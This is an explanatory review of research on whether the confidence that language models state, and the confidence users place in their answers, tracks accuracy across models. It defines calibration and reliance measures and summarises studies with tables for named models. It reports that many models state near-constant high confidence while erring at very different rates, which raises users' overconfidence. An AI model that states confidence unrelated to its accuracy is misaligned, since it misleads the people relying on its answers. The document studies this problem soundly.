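# How user confidence in AI outputs tracks accuracy across models of differing capability

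## Accuracy, stated confidence and user confidence

Large language models differ considerably in how often they are wrong. Whether users notice this difference, and rely less on a model that makes more errors, is a separate question. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and human–computer interaction each study part of it.

Suppose someone asks two models when the Suez Canal opened. One answers that it opened in 1869 under the direction of the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps. The other gives the same sentence with the year 1859. The first answer is correct; 1859 is the year digging began. Both answers are specific, and neither includes a hedge such as "probably" or "I think", so a reader who doesn't already know the date can't tell from the wording which one is wrong. That reader has to check a second source or rely on what they know about the two models.

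### What the terms mean

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's answers to a given set of questions that are correct, as marked against an answer key. The *error rate* is the share of the answers given that are wrong. If a model can decline to answer, or *abstain*, its accuracy depends on whether the declined questions are counted. For example, a model that is asked 100 questions, declines 20, and gets 60 right and 20 wrong is right on 75% of the questions it answered but 60% of those it was asked. Both figures are true, but readers can easily confuse them if the denominator isn't stated.

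*Internal confidence* is the probability that a model's computation assigns to its answer. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word), and researchers can sometimes access these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study of how readers judge model answers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues use them to measure internal confidence in two ways. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. For a short free-text answer, they show the model the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of "true". Longer texts are harder to measure because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the passage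 grows, so researchers often correct for length.

Chatbot users normally see none of these numbers. They may see *stated confidence*, which is how sure the model says it is, as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words ("almost certainly"). Researchers obtain it by asking for it in the prompt, and rewording the request can change the figure. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also list hedging and refusals, which people read as signs of doubt. They warn that these signals are not interchangeable. A model's internal probabilities can match its accuracy when its stated numbers do not, or the other way round.

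*User confidence* is the probability a person assigns to the model's answer being correct. Steyvers and colleagues call it human confidence. They show participants a question with the model's explanation, withhold the model's internal probabilities, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. Someone who saw only the 1859 answer about the canal might well say 90%.

### Reliance

Confidence is a belief, and *reliance* is what the person does with the answer. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review covering autopilots and industrial controls, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong answer, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one.

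In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the model's answer, and can then revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the measures used in these experiments. The *agreement fraction* is how often the person agrees with the model. The *switch fraction* is how often the person changes their first answer after seeing the model's. For numerical estimates, the *weight of advice* is how far the person moves towards the model's answer, as a share of the distance between that answer and their first guess. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the model's 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

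These counts don't distinguish right advice from wrong advice, so a researcher has to split the answers by correctness to measure over-reliance and under-reliance. Even then, a person who wrote 1859 before seeing the model's 1859 counts as having accepted a wrong answer, although the model changed nothing. Some researchers therefore look only at cases in which the person and the model initially disagree. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the model's right answer, and *relative self-reliance* is how often a person who starts out right keeps their answer when the model's is wrong. Reliance is harder to measure in conversation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a chat has no single moment of acceptance, and that a user may accept one part of a reply and reject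 another.

Not everyone agrees that accepting a wrong answer is always a fault. As Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a person who is right 60% of the time does well to follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and on the rare occasion when the system fails, following it was still the sensible policy. They would judge the strategy: follow the system when one expects it to do better than oneself. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as

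$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right],$$

the probability that the final answer $a$ is the system's answer $y^{AI}$, given that the system's answer differs from the person's own, $y^{H}$. They then divide the person's losses into a part that comes from following the system too often or too seldom, and a part that comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Someone can side with the system in exactly the right share of disagreements and still pick the wrong ones. A single accepted error is thus weak evidence about anyone's judgement. The rate of accepted errors over many answers is better evidence, especially next to the accuracy of the system.

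### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. Researchers measure both for models and for users, and need only a confidence figure for each answer and whether it was right.

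In a hypothetical set of ten answers, a model states 90% confidence in four, 60% in another four and 40% in the other two.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 10 points too high |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 points too low |

The standard measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it, $|B_m|$:

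$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the ten answers this comes to 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12, so confidence differs from accuracy by 12 points on average. The measure ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. *Overconfidence*, which is average confidence minus accuracy when that is positive, is only 8 points here (68% against 60%), because underconfidence on the two answers at 40% offsets some of the excess elsewhere. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress. With all ten answers in a single bin, it would fall from 0.12 to 0.08.

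For discrimination the usual measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC). Imagine accepting only the answers above some level of confidence, and then lowering that level step by step. Each step lets in some share of the right answers and some share of the wrong ones, and plotting one share against the other traces a curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. In the notation of *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), where $C^+$ is the confidence of a right answer and $C^-$ that of a wrong one,

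$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C^+ = C^-).$$

An AUC of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The six right and four wrong answers in the table make 24 pairs. The three right answers at 90% outrank the three wrong answers at 60% and 40%, which gives 9 pairs, and the two right answers at 60% outrank the wrong one at 40%, which gives 2 more. Another 8 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. The AUC is therefore (11 + 4) / 24, or about 0.63, which is modestly better than chance. How ties are counted matters a good deal when a model states round numbers. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit and would yield 0.46 on these ten answers, which looks worse than chance.

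Confidence can perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who gets 60% of answers right and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. That person's AUC is a perfect 1, yet their average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high. Fleming and Lau also caution that AUC depends on how well someone does at the task itself, so the same person can score higher on easy questions than on hard ones. If someone guesses blindly between two options, their right answers are luck, and no degree of self-knowledge could distinguish them from the wrong ones. If a more accurate model has a higher AUC, part of the difference may therefore be because the questions are easier for that model.

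The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The ten answers score 0.24. A model that stated 60% on all ten would also score 0.24, although it would be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. The scores match because the original ten's penalty for poor calibration (0.015) happens to cancel their credit for discrimination (also 0.015), and the Brier score alone doesn't show either amount.

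### Within one model and between two

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions and state 90% confidence on every answer. Model A is right 90% of the time and model B 70%. The ECE is 0 for A and 0.20 for B, but the AUC is 0.5 for both because every pair of answers is a tie. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the confidence of a model like A is perfectly calibrated yet uninformative about any particular answer. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

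A user who trusts the confidence stated by both models will be 90% confident in every answer. Model A is right 90% of the time and model B 70%, so the user is calibrated for A and 20 points overconfident for B. If the user accepts all 100 answers from each model, they accept 10 errors from A and 30 from B.

Confidence tracks accuracy *within a model* when it is higher on the model's right answers than on its wrong ones, which helps a user decide which answers to check. It tracks accuracy *between models* when it is higher for more accurate models, which helps a user decide which model to consult and how much checking to do. The flat 90% helps with neither decision because it is the same for every answer and every model.

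Stated confidence can show which model is more accurate without showing which answers are wrong, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 answers right and model B gets 70. If stated confidence is 90% on all of A's answers and 70% on all of B's, users can tell that A is more accurate, but not which 30 of B's answers are wrong. Suppose instead that A's stated confidence is 92% on right answers and 72% on wrong ones, while B's is 99% and 69%. Confidence then perfectly separates right from wrong answers within each model, but it averages 90% for both, so comparing the averages would not show that B errs more often.

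For the same reason, a single AUC for the pooled answers of several models can be misleading. If A always states 90% confidence and B always states 70%, the pooled AUC is about 0.66, even though neither model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The apparent discrimination comes entirely from the difference between the models.

Lee and See drew a similar distinction for people's trust in machines. In their terms, *resolution* is how precisely trust differentiates levels of capability, and it is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system, or follows changes in its capability over time. The user who gives 90% to both models has no resolution between them, even if 90% is sensible for model A.

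We can safely call A the better model only on the 100 questions in the example. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on a test's fixed questions) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider population of similar questions). A model can have a clear lead on the test without having one in that wider population. A user's own questions may also be unlike anything in the test. Suppose model A scores 85% on a broad examination and model B scores 80%, but on the tenancy law of one small country A scores 60% and B scores 75%. Most people would call A the more capable model, and on average over many subjects they would be right. But A is the worse model for a tenant there with a question about a deposit, and if user confidence tracked accuracy on such questions, it would be lower for A than for B.

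## Five models with near-equal stated confidence and unequal accuracy

Models can state almost the same confidence while making errors at very different rates. In 2025, Sun, Li, Wang and Goette asked five language models 10,000 yes-or-no questions and had each model estimate how likely its answers were to be right. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which have eight and three billion parameters. Of the five, o1 is the one that reasons at length before answering. All five models date from before 2025, so the figures describe an earlier generation.

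### How the researchers built the questions

Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Sun and colleagues used a logic program to derive further facts from these triples. For example, if a person is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the person is in Japan. The method comes from *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a tool that tests language models for factual errors. A question that agrees with a derived fact has the answer "yes", and one that contradicts it has the answer "no", so nobody has to label the answers by hand. Because the questions combine facts, a model can't always answer by recalling a single sentence.

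Sun and colleagues checked the relations by hand, kept 476 of them, and had GPT-4o phrase each question as "Is it true that ...?" The final set has 200 questions for each combination of ten subject areas and five types of reasoning.

Each model was instructed to think step by step, choose yes or no even if unsure, and list the facts it had used. It then had to give separate percentage probabilities that its answer, its facts and its reasoning were correct. Since no model could abstain, accuracy here is very nearly the share of all questions answered correctly. The comparison with confidence leaves out between 10 and 250 answers per model because the output broke off or gave confidence in words.

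Guessing earns 50% on such a test, and a model can be right for bad reasons. For example, Li and colleagues asked an older model, Llama 2 7B, whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had served in the same war. It answered yes, which is correct because both served in the First World War. But in its explanation, Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in Chechnya.

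### Confidence across the five models

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |

(Each column is rounded separately.) From GPT-3.5 to o1, accuracy more than doubles, but stated confidence rises by only one point. Someone who saw only the confidence figures would have almost no reason to prefer o1. The results were also stable when the researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o six times each on the same questions. GPT-3.5 had 35% accuracy and 94% confidence every time, while GPT-4o stayed within two points on accuracy and one on confidence.

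Llama 3.1 breaks the pattern. It is as accurate as GPT-4o but states 86% confidence on average, so its overconfidence is close to o1's although it makes many more errors. A user who ranked the five models by stated confidence would put Llama 3.1 last, below GPT-3.5, which is 28 points less accurate. The prompt and the questions may partly explain its lower confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 524 trivia questions, with a prompt that simply asked for confidence as a percentage. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of their answers, and every model did so on at least 72%.

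Part of the bunching near 95% probably comes from how models use a percentage scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that for each of six models, the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of confidence reports. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better when the models used a scale from 0 to 20 instead. Most users never ask for a number, and the table cannot show whether GPT-3.5 sounds as sure as o1 in ordinary prose.

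The 35% for GPT-3.5 is also odd because random guessing should score about 50%. Reversing every answer would have given about 65%, slightly better than GPT-4o. A score this low suggests a systematic bias, possibly towards answering "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to decide, and that step-by-step prompting generally makes this worse. A model that always answered "no" would score 35% if "yes" were the right answer to 65% of the questions. But Song and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5, and Sun and colleagues do not report the share of "yes" answers in their key, so this explanation is a guess.

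Whatever its cause, the low score makes GPT-3.5 an awkward example of a weak model. Forced choice may also have lowered the score. In the earlier *Drowzee* tests, where models could say "I don't know" and Li and colleagues counted that as acceptable, 42% of GPT-3.5's responses were faulty, but the comparison is loose because the questions and marking also differed. The evidence that stated confidence stays flat doesn't depend on GPT-3.5, since Llama 3.2 and o1 both score above chance and differ by 12 points in accuracy, yet state 94% and 95% confidence.

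Sun and colleagues also tried a more cautious measure, multiplying each model's confidence in its facts by its confidence in its reasoning. This lowered overconfidence to between 16 and 24 points for four of the models and to 52 for GPT-3.5. They took the gap between this product and the model's stated confidence in its answer as a sign of the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. That interpretation is doubtful because a yes-or-no answer can be right when the facts behind it are wrong, as with Karbyshev. Confidence in the answer should therefore be higher than confidence that the facts and reasoning are both sound.

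### Confidence within each model

Stated confidence did carry some information about individual answers. For each model the researchers fitted a straight line,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{confidence} - 1),$$

in which $\beta_0$ is the accuracy predicted at 100% stated confidence and $\beta_1$ is the slope. For a perfectly calibrated model both would equal 1.

| Model | Predicted accuracy at 100% confidence | Fall in accuracy per 10-point fall in confidence | Standard deviation of confidence (points) | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
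|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 14 points | 4.5 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 26 points | 5.3 | 0.27 |
| o1 | 86% | 28 points | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 15 points | 10.2 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 7 points | 7.5 | 0.09 |

All the slopes are positive, so confidence tracked accuracy within every model, but the slopes for GPT-4o and o1 are far too steep. When GPT-4o's stated confidence falls from 100% to 90%, the line predicts that its accuracy falls by 26 points, to about 54%. If its confidence were well calibrated, accuracy would fall by only 10 points.

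A stated confidence of 90% corresponds to about 29% accuracy for GPT-3.5, 58% for o1 and 68% for Llama 3.1. A developer with an answer key could build a table converting each model's stated confidence to accuracy, but a user without the key can't. A correction learned on one model would mislead the user on the next.

Llama 3.1 has a much gentler slope than GPT-4o and o1 but a slightly higher correlation between confidence and performance, because its confidence varies over a wider range. The correlations therefore don't support Sun and colleagues' view that the steeper slopes of GPT-4o and o1 are evidence of a stronger link in more advanced models. A steep slope can simply mean that large differences in accuracy correspond to differences of only a few points in confidence. The published figures imply that GPT-4o's confidence was only about 3 points higher for right answers than for wrong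 ones, compared with about 6 points for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 also had the best discrimination of the seven small models in the trivia test, with an AUC of 0.68, although Cacioli considers even that signal unusable when so many answers have maximum confidence.

### People on the same questions

For a human benchmark, Sun and colleagues picked 2,000 of the questions, checked that each was unambiguous, and recruited participants through the online platform Prolific in January 2025. Participants each answered ten questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

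The payment rule, which had no equivalent for the models, rewarded people for stating their confidence honestly. For one randomly chosen question, the computer drew a number between 0 and 100. If the number was below the person's stated confidence, they won the prize only if their answer was right. Otherwise, the number drawn was their percentage chance of winning. Someone who was 60% sure of an answer but stated 70% would, on a draw of 65, have to rely on that answer instead of getting a 65% chance of winning.

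People were right 66% of the time and 70% confident on average, so they were overconfident by 4 points. On the same 2,000 questions, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time with 94% confidence, and o1 was right 81% of the time with 96% confidence. The human figures exclude participants who gave confidence below 50% on half or more of their questions. This exclusion is sensible because anyone who thinks "yes" is less than 50% likely should answer "no". Including these participants would lower average confidence by less than two points.

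When people claimed certainty, they were as overconfident as the models. Their predicted accuracy at 100% confidence was 81%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o and 92% for o1. But at 90% confidence, people were right about 76% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4o and 66% for o1. People were much better calibrated on average, mainly because they were willing to say 60% or 70%. They were no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Confidence accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether a human answer was right, compared with 8% to 11% for GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1.

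### What happened when people saw a model's answer

In a second experiment, participants answered ten questions from the same pool and gave their confidence, and could then revise both. The researchers analysed data from 1,161 people, randomly assigned to three groups. The control group revised without help. The second group saw a model's name and answer, such as "GPT-4o answered Yes to this question", and the third also saw the model's stated confidence. No group saw an explanation.

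| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Answer and stated confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Compared with the control group, people who saw only the model's answer were 5.6 points more accurate and 4.2 points more overconfident. People who also saw the model's confidence were 7.1 points more accurate and 7.6 points more overconfident than the control group. The difference in overconfidence between the two treatments is statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

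The results differed sharply with the model's confidence. When it was above 90%, seeing the answer raised people's accuracy by about 10 points, or about 12 if they also saw the model's stated confidence. When it was between 80% and 90%, accuracy did not improve, and overconfidence rose by 13 points with the answer alone and 16 with the stated confidence. The pattern was nearly the same in the group that never saw the stated confidence, which weakens Sun and colleagues' suggestion that confidence signals help people tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. A simpler explanation is that the models' more confident answers were more often right (nearly 80% of the time, against about 50% for the rest) and that people followed both kinds, evidently even when they saw a figure like 85%.

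Seeing the model's answer did the most harm when both the person and the model had relatively low confidence. It lowered accuracy by an estimated 3 or 4 points and raised overconfidence by roughly 20. These cases made up only 19% of the total because people and models tend to be unsure about different questions. The correlation between their confidence levels was just 0.08.

The experiment doesn't show whether people trust a better model more. For each question, the researchers picked a model at random from the three most accurate, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, and they report the effects for all three together. No participant saw an answer from GPT-3.5. Participants also rated their own final answer, so when it differed from the model's, the rating didn't measure their confidence in the model's answer.

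### Why higher accuracy could still leave people worse off

Sun and colleagues argue that an increase in accuracy may not be worth a little extra overconfidence when people act on how sure they feel. For example, a shopkeeper might have to judge whether a festival will go ahead and then decide how much stock to order. The stock pays off only if the judgement is right, and the surer the shopkeeper is, the more they order.

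In their model, $p$ is the true probability that the judgement is right, $b$ is overconfidence, $e$ is the amount invested, $\pi$ is the payoff per unit if the judgement is right, and $c(e)$ is the cost. The person invests up to the point where the cost of one more unit equals its *perceived* benefit, $(p+b)\pi$. Their actual welfare depends on the true probability:

$$W = p\,\pi\,e - c(e).$$

Writing $e'$ for how strongly investment responds to confidence, the effects of a small rise in overconfidence and in accuracy are

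$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial b} = -\pi\,b\,e' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial p} = \pi\,(e - b\,e').$$

More overconfidence always lowers welfare if investment responds to it. More accuracy raises the expected return on the existing investment, $\pi e$, but it also raises confidence, so someone who already invests too much invests even more. The second effect can outweigh the first if the present investment is small and responds strongly to confidence. When accuracy and overconfidence rise by equal amounts, as they roughly did in the group that saw both answer and number, welfare falls if $e < 2\,b\,e'$.

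Whether welfare rises or falls depends on the cost function. Suppose accuracy rises from 62% to 70% and overconfidence from 6 to 14 points, close to that group's results. If cost grows with the square of the investment, welfare rises by about a fifth. If it grows exponentially, as in the example Sun and colleagues use, welfare falls when a unit returns between about 1.2 and 1.7 times what the first unit costs, and rises when it returns more. Welfare therefore falls only for ventures that were barely worth starting. The participants invested nothing beyond their answers, so the experiment provides no estimate of $e'$, which the argument depends on.

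## How well the models of 2026 state their own confidence

Models released in 2026 can differ by ten points or more in their average stated confidence on the same questions, whereas four of the five older models that Sun and colleagues tested averaged 94% or 95%. But the 2026 models' differences don't reliably follow accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a quiz of 34 questions in three variants, so each model gave 102 answers. For each question, the model had to read a value from an image of a chart, sometimes take one further step of reasoning, and state its confidence.

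| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a stated confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol made 3 errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 16. Fable 5 was exactly as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its stated confidence was almost nine percentage points lower. A user who ranked the six models by stated confidence would put Gemini 3.1 Pro second and Fable 5 fifth.

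The other five models made between 3 and 6 errors each, too few to rank them. Gemini 3.1 Pro oddly got 11 of the 34 one-step questions wrong but only 5 of the 68 two-step questions. A model that misreads charts should do worse when it also has to reason about what it read, so something about the one-step questions, such as the form of answer they required, may explain part of the gap.

### Average confidence on harder tasks

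The same mismatch appears with newer models on a task where most answers are wrong. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the person who wrote a text, without web access or a list of candidates. The models had to give their best guess, even when unsure, and a confidence figure. The results below cover about 3,100 public texts: stories, research papers, peer reviews and Reddit comments. The last column is calculated from the other columns and the share of answers in each group.

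| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Accuracy when confidence was 25% or more | Accuracy when confidence was below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 87% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 76% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 53% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 52% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 42.8% | 7% | under 1% |

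DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the least accurate model and stated by far the highest confidence. Even without it, stated confidence does not rank the models by accuracy, because both Gemini models stated more confidence than Fable 5.2 and were right much less often. The two Claude models stated less confidence than their accuracy warranted, and the others stated more.

These accuracy figures depend heavily on the mix of texts. A commercial detector labelled about half of the public peer reviews as AI-generated, and identifying a human author for those is nearly impossible. Fable 5.2 named the listed reviewer for only 3.5% of the flagged reviews. It also ran at a higher reasoning setting than the Gemini and GPT models, which may explain part of its lead.

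Whether a confidence figure is too high or too low also depends on which claim it refers to. In a separate test, Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to identify the company, model family and exact version that had produced each text, and to give one confidence figure for the whole answer. On texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Fable 5.2 stated less than 50% confidence in 771 of its 973 answers, and named the right company in 769 of those 771. It named the exact model for only 11% of all the texts in the test. Its stated confidence was therefore far too low for the company and probably too high for the version.

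Average confidence came closer to accuracy in a study of faces. In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed models 66 real photographs and 132 AI-generated portraits, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or AI-generated and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. They tested 14 models in June 2026 and five new releases in July. The accuracy figures are balanced, so the two groups of images count equally even though there were twice as many AI-generated portraits.

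Most of the June models were overconfident. The worst was Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model from Meta, which stated 87.5% confidence and was right 58.3% of the time, a gap of 29 points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was within 0.1 points of its 92.8% accuracy. Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 0.8. Four of the July models rank in the same order by stated confidence as by accuracy: GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Terra (a mid-priced model in the same family as Sol) and Kimi K3. The two rankings no longer match when Llama 4 Maverick is included, because it stated more confidence than Fable 5, whose accuracy was 30 points higher.

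The near-perfect figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is partly luck. If its average confidence weights each of the 198 images equally, it should be compared with the model's plain accuracy of about 91%, which makes the gap 2 points. The same adjustment makes Fable 5 about 9 points underconfident. Kim and colleagues also ran the test five times, each with different labelled examples at the start of the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% but fell to 84.5% on one run. Unless its confidence also fell, the model was about 8 points overconfident on that run.

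### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A second, harder task from Sánchez shows how closely confidence tracks accuracy within each model. He wrote synthetic finance and insurance documents, including credit memos, committee minutes and investment mandates, and 41 questions that require combining facts from several documents. One question might be whether a fund may add to a position, which depends on the version of the mandate in force on a given date, a clause in that version and the fund's current value. Each model searched the files with software tools and answered every question three times. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other the model had to find them among the rest.

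The table covers the second condition and leaves out 14 answers that had no confidence figure. The averages and the AUC are calculated from Sánchez's published counts, which group the answers into four confidence bands. The AUC is approximate because answers in the same band count as ties.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Wrong answers stated at 80% or more | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
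| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 81% | 89% | 16 of 23 | 0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81% | 88% | 18 of 23 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 98% | 24 of 26 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 74% | 85% | 15 of 32 | 0.85 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 74% | 95% | 25 of 32 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 94% | 22 of 31 | 0.66 |

The models stated a confidence of 80% or more for 120 of the 167 wrong answers (72%) and for 97% of the right ones. Sánchez's conclusion that a model "states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong" is too strong for these counts. Answers stated at 80% or more were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 73% for answers stated below 80%. Low confidence was a good reason to check an answer, but the models gave it in only 64 of 723 cases.

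Stated confidence is more useful from some models than from others. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% confidence or more on 118 of its 123 answers, so its ratings give users little help in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3.8-Max stated less than 60% on ten answers, all of which were wrong, and 90% or more on 76, of which 71 were right.

These results have several limitations. With 41 questions and one author, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points either way, and Sánchez declines to rank the models. Fable 5 gave more than half of its answers after using up its search allowance, compared with a fifth for GPT-5.6 Sol and almost none for the others.

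The grading is a more serious problem. An automatic grader looked for the expected text in each answer and rejected some correct answers because they used another form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When Sánchez let the grader accept a few equivalent forms, 46 answers across both conditions changed from wrong to right. He also found that two of the 41 questions were defective and that the expected answer to a third question included information the question hadn't asked for. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence falls from 72% to about 50%, so most of the answers that changed to right must have been confident ones. The original grading therefore probably makes the models look more overconfident, and worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, than they are. The regrading doesn't change the confidence levels the models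 stated, including GPT-5.6 Sol's near-constant 98%.

In the authorship test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better for some models than for others. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated at least 25% confidence, and 7% of the time otherwise. Keeping only the answers that met this threshold would discard three-quarters of all its answers but only a fifth of the correct ones. The same rule would keep 72% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's answers, and 93% of those would be wrong. The Claude models rarely made confident mistakes. Wrong names stated with at least 80% confidence made up 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers and 0.4% of Opus 5.5's, compared with 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, slightly over 3% for the two Gemini models and 5.1% for DeepSeek.

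Authorship may be an unusually favourable task for this kind of separation, because a model either has or hasn't seen much of a person's writing in training. Desai and colleagues found that a model's own rating of how well it knows a writer predicts whether it can identify them. Opus 5.5 correctly named the author of 56% of the stories by writers it rated as known to it, and of under 1% of the rest. The documents in Sánchez's task gave no such clue, since a model can find a mandate, read it correctly and still have the wrong version.

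On the portraits, confidence only modestly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For most of the June models, average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by no more than two points, and for some it was higher on the wrong ones. The largest difference among the June models was 7.8 points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.3 for Fable 5 and 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Fable 5's verdicts were more informative than these averages. The model correctly identified all 132 AI-generated images, so it was right whenever it called a portrait real. Its only mistakes were calling real photographs AI-generated, which accounted for 10% of its "AI" verdicts.

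### Confidence changes less than difficulty

Much of the variation between these studies comes from how hard the questions were. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that they stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the average is a poor guide to current models. The pattern across question sets is more useful, with overconfidence on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where the models were right 59% of the time, and mostly underconfidence on easier science and reading questions.

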